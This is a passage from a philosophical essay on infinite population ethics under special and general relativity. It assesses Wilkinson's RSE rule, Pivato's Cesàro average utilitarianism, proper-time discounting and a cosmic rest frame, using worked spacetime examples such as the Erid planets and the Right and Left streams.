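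The advantage does not carry over to the streams. Suppose every life in Right is worth 2. Starting from (−3, 0), Right's total is then twice Left's. Starting from (−3, 2), the region contains 100 lives from Right and 500 from Left when R² is 1,005, so Left leads by 500 to 200. We can make the ratio in Left's favour as large as we like by choosing a starting point closer to the edge of the agent's past light cone. RSE therefore cannot rank Right above Left even if Right's lives are a million times better. If Wilkinson is right that most real decisions resemble the streams, this result is more damaging than RSE's failure to rank the outcomes in the Erid case.

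One repair is to use only the event at which the agent chooses, which all observers can identify. From (0, 0), Moving and Stationary are equally good and Improved is better than both. But the area of the region is infinite when a = 0, and the streams are again undefined.

Even for Erid, starting from the agent's position gives the right answer only because the planet begins to move at the moment of choice. Real travellers decide before they arrive. If the traveller chooses at (−3, 0) and disturbs Erid at (0, 0), starting from the agent's position gives Stationary a permanent lead, although the lives are the same as before.

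Moving the starting point a little way back along the agent's own path would make the regions finite, but the ranking would again depend on the agent's speed. An agent at rest would start from (−3, 0) and find Right and Left equal. An agent moving left through (0, 0) at a third of the speed of light would start from (−3, 1) and find Left better.

### The later work on longtermism

Tarsney and Wilkinson's 2023 working paper examines whether an infinite universe undermines longtermism, the view that the value of present actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future. It does not rely on RSE or cite the paper that introduced it.

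Their argument rests on two weaker principles. The first, Sum of Differences, ranks one world above another if the differences in value at each location have a positive sum whatever order they are added in. The locations can be people or points in spacetime. As with Meacham's rule, the ranking doesn't depend on the observer's speed. With points as locations, the principle gives no ranking in either Erid or the streams, because each case has infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s. With people as locations, it ranks the two Erids as equally good.

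The second principle compares risky options. It multiplies each value a location might have by how much the choice changes the probability of that value there, then adds up the results across all values and locations. For example, raising the chance that an infinite population of happy people will exist from 50 to 51 per cent gives a total of +∞, so the change is an improvement.

Tarsney and Wilkinson use this second principle to set aside much of the infinite future. In some versions of the flat-lambda model, random fluctuations keep producing conscious brains forever after the stars have died. Present actions may affect which of these brains appear, but we have no evidence that any particular brain is more likely after one action than after another. The differences in probability are therefore 0, so the brains don't affect the comparison. RSE can't set them aside this way, because it compares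 what would actually happen.

The two principles do not cover every case, such as a choice that changes the probability of a future population with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that a rule that depends on positions in space and time might help there, but the example they cite is Wilkinson's earlier expansionism, which assumes that all observers measure the same distances and times. They conclude that the correct theory for infinite worlds is not yet clear.

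## Averaging across reference frames, and using either rule in curved spacetime

The small leads that prevent RSE from ranking the two Erids don't affect an average over an infinite population. Pivato (2023), in *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime*, ranks worlds by such an average and aims to make it independent of the observer's position and velocity.

### How the average works

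If we number people 1, 2, 3 and so on, the Cesàro average of their utilities is the limit of the average over the first N people as N grows. Like a plain total, it depends on the order of counting. Pivato therefore lets positions in spacetime fix the order, and he uses many reference frames at once:

1. Choose a central frame, a point c in its coordinates, and a measure of the distance between frames that grows with their relative speed.
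2. For each r, take every frame within distance r of the central one. In each of them, draw a ball of radius r around the point with coordinates c.
3. Collect everyone whose whole life fits inside the ball in at least one of these frames. Call this group N(r).
4. Average the utilities in N(r) and let r grow. The limit is the value of the world.

If Erid moves at 0.8 of the speed of light and c is at (0, 0), its nth life is at (n, 0) in the frame in which Erid is at rest, and it is no closer to the origin in any other frame. Once r is large enough to include that frame, the nth life therefore joins when r passes n, in Moving as in Stationary. The average is 1 in both worlds, so they are equally good. In Improved, where every life is worth 2, the average is 2.

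The population must meet three conditions. Mortality requires every person to join N(r) at some r, which excludes anyone who lives forever. Local finiteness requires N(r) to be finite for each r. Subexponential growth requires the ratio of the size of N(r + R) to the size of N(r) to approach 1 as r grows, for every fixed R. A population that doubled with each unit of r would fail this condition, because half its members would always have joined within the last unit.

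Suppose another observer chooses a different point c′ and a different central frame, and collects groups N′(r). Let R* be the larger of the distance between the two points and the distance between the two frames. By the triangle inequality, N′(r) includes everyone in N(r − R*) and no one outside N(r + R*). Under the growth condition, the people in N(r + R*) but not in N(r − R*) become a vanishing share of the total as r grows. If utilities are bounded, those people cannot affect the limit, so both observers get the same average.

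Pivato's *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* derives the rule from five axioms, building on a theorem in Pivato (2020). First, a world is better if a positive share of people move from one kind of life to a better one and nobody else changes. Second, the ranking is continuous. Third, people whose lives are the same in both worlds do not affect the comparison. Fourth, renumbering people makes no difference if the share of the first N who move beyond place N goes to 0 as N grows. Fifth, the ranking depends only on the sequence of lives, in the order in which people join.

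The theorem covers only "regular" outcomes, in which each simple kind of life has a definite frequency. It excludes, for example, the sequence 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, followed by four 1s and four −1s and so on, which has no Cesàro average because its running average keeps swinging between 0 and just over 1/3. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) finds that when it extends its axioms from regular outcomes to all bounded streams, they are also compatible with rules that compare long-run totals.

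### What the average ignores

An added life worth 100 changes the average over the first N people by about 100/N, which goes to 0 as N grows, so under this rule saving one life or a billion lives doesn't make a world better. Pivato notes that one could apply the rule to the agent's future light cone alone, but this doesn't help if the population there is also infinite.

An infinite group can also have a share of 0. The Eridians lie along a single line, so if people fill the rest of spacetime evenly, the Eridians' fraction of N(r) shrinks towards 0 as r grows. Doubling the value of every Eridian life would then not affect the result.

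The rule can even ignore a benefit to everyone. Give person n an extra 1/n. The average gain over the first 1,000 people is 0.0075, and it goes to 0 as we include more. This violates Weak Pareto, under which a world is better if it is better for everyone. Pivato proves that every ranking of this general kind has the same defect. His proof places people along a line and uses four worlds, with one person for each whole number n, positive, negative or zero:

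| World | Position of person n | Utility of person n |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9n | 4n |
| X | 9n − 3 | 4n − 1 |
| Y | 9n − 6 | 4n − 2 |
| Z | 9n | 4n + 1 |

Counting outward from position 1, the utilities in W are 0, 4, −4, 8, … and those in X are −1, 3, −5, 7, …. W is higher at every place, so a rule that depends only on the list and satisfies Weak Pareto ranks W above X. The same reasoning ranks X above Y when counting from −2, and Y above Z when counting from −5. If the choice of centre makes no difference, W is better than Z. But Z has the same people in the same positions as W, each better off by 1. Utilities need not be unbounded, since the proof only requires an endless series of better and worse lives.

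Pivato accepts this drawback partly because the alternatives have drawbacks too. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, he points out that strengthening the principle of impartiality always requires weakening the Pareto principle, and vice versa. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* likewise traces most impossibility results in the field to this conflict. Pivato adds that several rival rules leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

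He also doubts that anyone in one world is "the same person" as someone in another. A person with the same name, location and genes might lead a completely different life and develop a different personality. This doubt is reasonable for very different worlds, but the worlds an agent chooses between share a past. A patient who is already ill is plainly the same patient whether or not the doctor treats her. The doubt also doesn't affect the case of the extra life, which doesn't require us to identify anyone across worlds.

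Pivato responds more persuasively to a familiar objection to average utilitarianism. In finite populations, averaging can favour adding a few terrible lives over adding many mediocre ones. In infinite populations, it ranks a world where nearly everyone has a good life and a tiny share have terrible ones above a world where only a tiny share have good lives and the rest have mediocre ones. Pivato thinks this is "not obviously wrong", and many people would agree.

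### Measuring the distance between frames

The nesting argument needs a distance between frames that obeys the triangle inequality. Pivato suggests the square root of the kinetic energy of a particle of unit mass moving at the relative speed u of the two frames. With the speed of light equal to 1, this is

δ = √(1/√(1 − u²) − 1)

In Newtonian physics, the corresponding quantity is proportional to relative speed and satisfies the inequality, but in special relativity it does not. For a step of 0.8 times the speed of light, the quantity is √(5/3 − 1), or 0.816. Two such steps in the same direction combine to a speed of 1.6/1.64, or 0.976, times the speed of light. The quantity for that combined speed is 1.886, which is more than 1.633, the sum for the two separate steps.

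If we treat lives as points, the gap in the proof matters, because the value of a world can depend on the observer's speed even when all three conditions hold. Suppose a world consists of the streams Right and Left, with every life in Right worth 1 and every life in Left worth 0, and we start from (0, 0). In the frame used to describe the streams, N(10) contains 1,428 lives from each, so the average is ½. An observer moving left at 0.6 times the speed of light who uses their own frame as the central one gets 714 lives from Right and 2,856 from Left, so the average is 0.2.

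Rapidity, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the relative speed, avoids this problem. A step of 0.8 has a rapidity of 1.099, two steps in the same direction have exactly twice that, and the triangle inequality holds in every direction. But frames within rapidity r include speeds so close to that of light that the balls reach a distance of about re^r in the central frame. If lives are points, the growth condition fails both for lives on a light ray through the origin and for lives that fill four-dimensional spacetime evenly, whose count grows roughly as e^(2r).

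The evenly spread population satisfies the condition once we account for the space and time that real lives take up. Suppose each life contains a ball of some minimum radius ε in the central frame. A frame at rapidity η stretches that ball by a factor of e^η in one direction, so the life can fit within radius r in that frame only if e^η is at most r/ε. Everyone in N(r) then lies within about r²/ε of the origin, and the count grows no faster than r⁸. For an evenly spread population it grows roughly as r⁶, which the condition allows. The minimum size also rules out people with speeds arbitrarily close to that of light, because length contraction would make their lives too thin to contain the ball.

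A polynomial limit alone is not enough. Pivato suggests that it is enough for the count to stay between two fixed multiples of the same power of r, but a count that doubles at r = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and is constant in between, can stay between r/2 and r while the ratio returns to 2 at each doubling.

Even with rapidity, the average still depends on which event is chosen as the origin. All the frames in Pivato's family share the same origin, (0, 0). He leaves out shifts of the origin on the grounds that a shift is equivalent to changing c. That is true within one frame, but a shift of one unit in the central frame becomes a much larger shift in the fastest frames.

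The world with both streams shows the effect, because people join in the same order that RSE counts them. If the frames share the event (−3, 0), the streams supply equal numbers of people and the average is ½. If they share (−3, 1), Left supplies two-thirds of the people and the average is 1/3. A world where everyone has utility 0.4 is therefore worse than this one by the first calculation and better by the second. The average has the same problem with starting points as RSE, though it does better when all the lives in a world are alike. For example, it ranks Right with lives worth 2 above Left with lives worth 1 from any starting point.

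### Discounting the future

Exponential discounting multiplies utility by a fixed factor below 1 for each unit of delay, so its rankings depend on the observer's speed. Pivato argues that relativity also removes its main justification, the principle economists call stationarity, which says that if two streams of utility begin with the same amount, dropping that amount should not change which is better. An observer who changes velocity also changes the times she assigns to future events, so she can satisfy stationarity only if she never accelerates. The effect is negligible for everyday decisions on Earth but can be large over an infinite future.

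As a partial repair, he discounts by proper time from the observer's current position. Two observers then agree when they meet, whatever their speeds. Preferences can still reverse as time passes, even for someone at rest. Suppose the discount is 5 per cent per unit of proper time, and the options are a benefit of 1 at (20, 12) and a benefit of 1.3 at (20, 0). From (0, 0), the proper times are 16 and 20 and the discounted values are 0.44 and 0.47, so the second benefit is better. Five units later, at (5, 0), the proper times are 9 and 15 and the values are 0.63 and 0.60, so the first is better.

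The repair also fails to keep totals finite. Every life in Right has a proper time of 0 from (0, 0) and keeps its full weight, so the discounted total is infinite. The total is also infinite for an evenly spread population, because infinitely many people live within any given proper time of the observer.

### RSE with gravity

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, which depends on matter and energy. In curved spacetime, the formula for the interval holds only over short distances. Wilkinson replaces it with the metric of the curved spacetime, a rule that gives the interval for each tiny step. Adding these intervals along the straightest path between two events gives a total on which all observers agree. If there are several such paths, he uses the one with the lowest total. Because time has a minus sign in the interval, this is the path on which a clock records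 the most time.

His worked example is Schwarzschild spacetime, which contains a single massive body and approximates spacetime near the Earth. For movement directly towards or away from the body, the metric is

ds² = dr² / (1 − k/r) − (1 − k/r) dt²

Here r measures distance from the centre and k depends on the body's mass. Far from the body, the formula approaches the one for flat spacetime. Nearer the body, 1 − k/r is smaller and clocks run slower. The regions bend near the body, but Wilkinson finds that if the starting point is in the agent's past, only a finite part of each region lies in the agent's future light cone.

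For expanding universes, he only conjectures that this still holds. It does hold when space is flat and expands for ever, as a short argument shows. Measure distances on a grid that expands with space and matches ordinary distance at the starting point. Let b be the grid distance that light covers between the starting point and the agent's choice, and L the distance it covers by a time t after the starting point. Since space expands, L is at most t. An event in the agent's future light cone at time t is at most L − b away. A traveller can reach it by moving at a constant fraction v of the speed of light, where v is at most 1 − b/L. Her clock reads t√(1 − v²), which is at least t√(b/L) and therefore at least √(bt). So every event within proper time R happens by t = R²/b, and the agent's light cone has finite volume up to any given time.

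Different starting points can still give conflicting results when space expands. In a universe that expands exponentially at rate H, the choice of starting point can delay one Erid's lives relative to the other's by any amount below the planets' relative rapidity divided by H. If 1/H is about 17 billion years, a nudge of one metre per second allows a delay of more than 50 years. RSE therefore still cannot rank the two Erids if births occur more often than once every 50 years.

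Gravity also complicates the matching of points between worlds, because an action that moves matter changes the curvature. Wilkinson matches points in the agent's future by their intervals from events that the worlds share, which lie outside the agent's future light cone. A point may then have several counterparts or none. He adds the values of multiple counterparts and assigns 0 when there is none. The starting point always has a counterpart because it lies in the shared past. Only the total value in each region affects the ranking.

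The regions still depend on matter. Pivato raises a related objection to ranking worlds by utility per unit of volume. The same surface can be a flat disc with finite area or, with a different metric, a hyperbolic plane with infinite area. In general relativity, matter and energy determine the geometry. Two universes could therefore contain the same people, at the same positions on the underlying spacetime and with the same quality of life, but differ in utility density because their lifeless matter is distributed differently. The same change could even raise the density in one universe and lower it in the other.

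RSE does not divide by volume, but a similar case affects it. Suppose one option puts a heavy body near Erid, so that Eridian clocks run 1 per cent slower than distant ones. By their own clocks, the Eridians live the same lives at the same intervals with or without the body. Of the clocks that could travel from the starting point to a late event on Erid, the one that records the most time spends most of the trip far from the body, where it runs at nearly the full rate. At R = 10,000, the region therefore contains about 9,900 lives with the body and 10,000 without it. The gap grows without limit as R increases, whatever the starting point. RSE therefore ranks the world without the body as better, although everyone fares equally well in both. This is worse than its failure to rank Moving and Stationary.

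### The cosmic rest frame

An expanding universe seems to offer a simpler solution. On large scales, matter and the background radiation left over from the Big Bang define a state of rest at each place, in which the radiation looks almost the same in all directions. The laws of physics still treat all constant velocities alike, as Wilkinson says, but any observer can measure their speed relative to the radiation. The Sun's is about 370 kilometres per second. Observers could all apply SE in this cosmic frame and reach the same ranking.

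Using cosmology in this way has some precedent. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord suggests the Big Bang as a canonical zero for time in a theory of infinitesimal probabilities. A single frame would also help Pivato's average, which would then need no distance between frames. In flat spacetime, changing the centre would move every ball by the same fixed amount, so the nesting argument would work.

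But SE would still give the wrong answer about Erid. In flat spacetime, everyone would now agree that leaving the planet at rest in the cosmic frame is better. Expansion reduces this advantage by gradually slowing the moving planet. With exponential expansion and an initial speed of 0.8c, the moving planet's clocks eventually lag cosmic time by a constant 0.29/H, or about five billion years. Vallentyne's rule, applied to cosmic time, would then give Stationary a permanent lead of about five billion years' worth of lives. Nothing about the background radiation explains why an Eridian's life should count for less because the planet once moved relative to it.

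The frame is also only approximate, since matter is unevenly distributed and the state of rest depends on how we average over it. SE requires an exact frame. If two possible Erids would move at equal speeds in opposite directions, a tiny change in the definition of rest determines which of them SE ranks higher.
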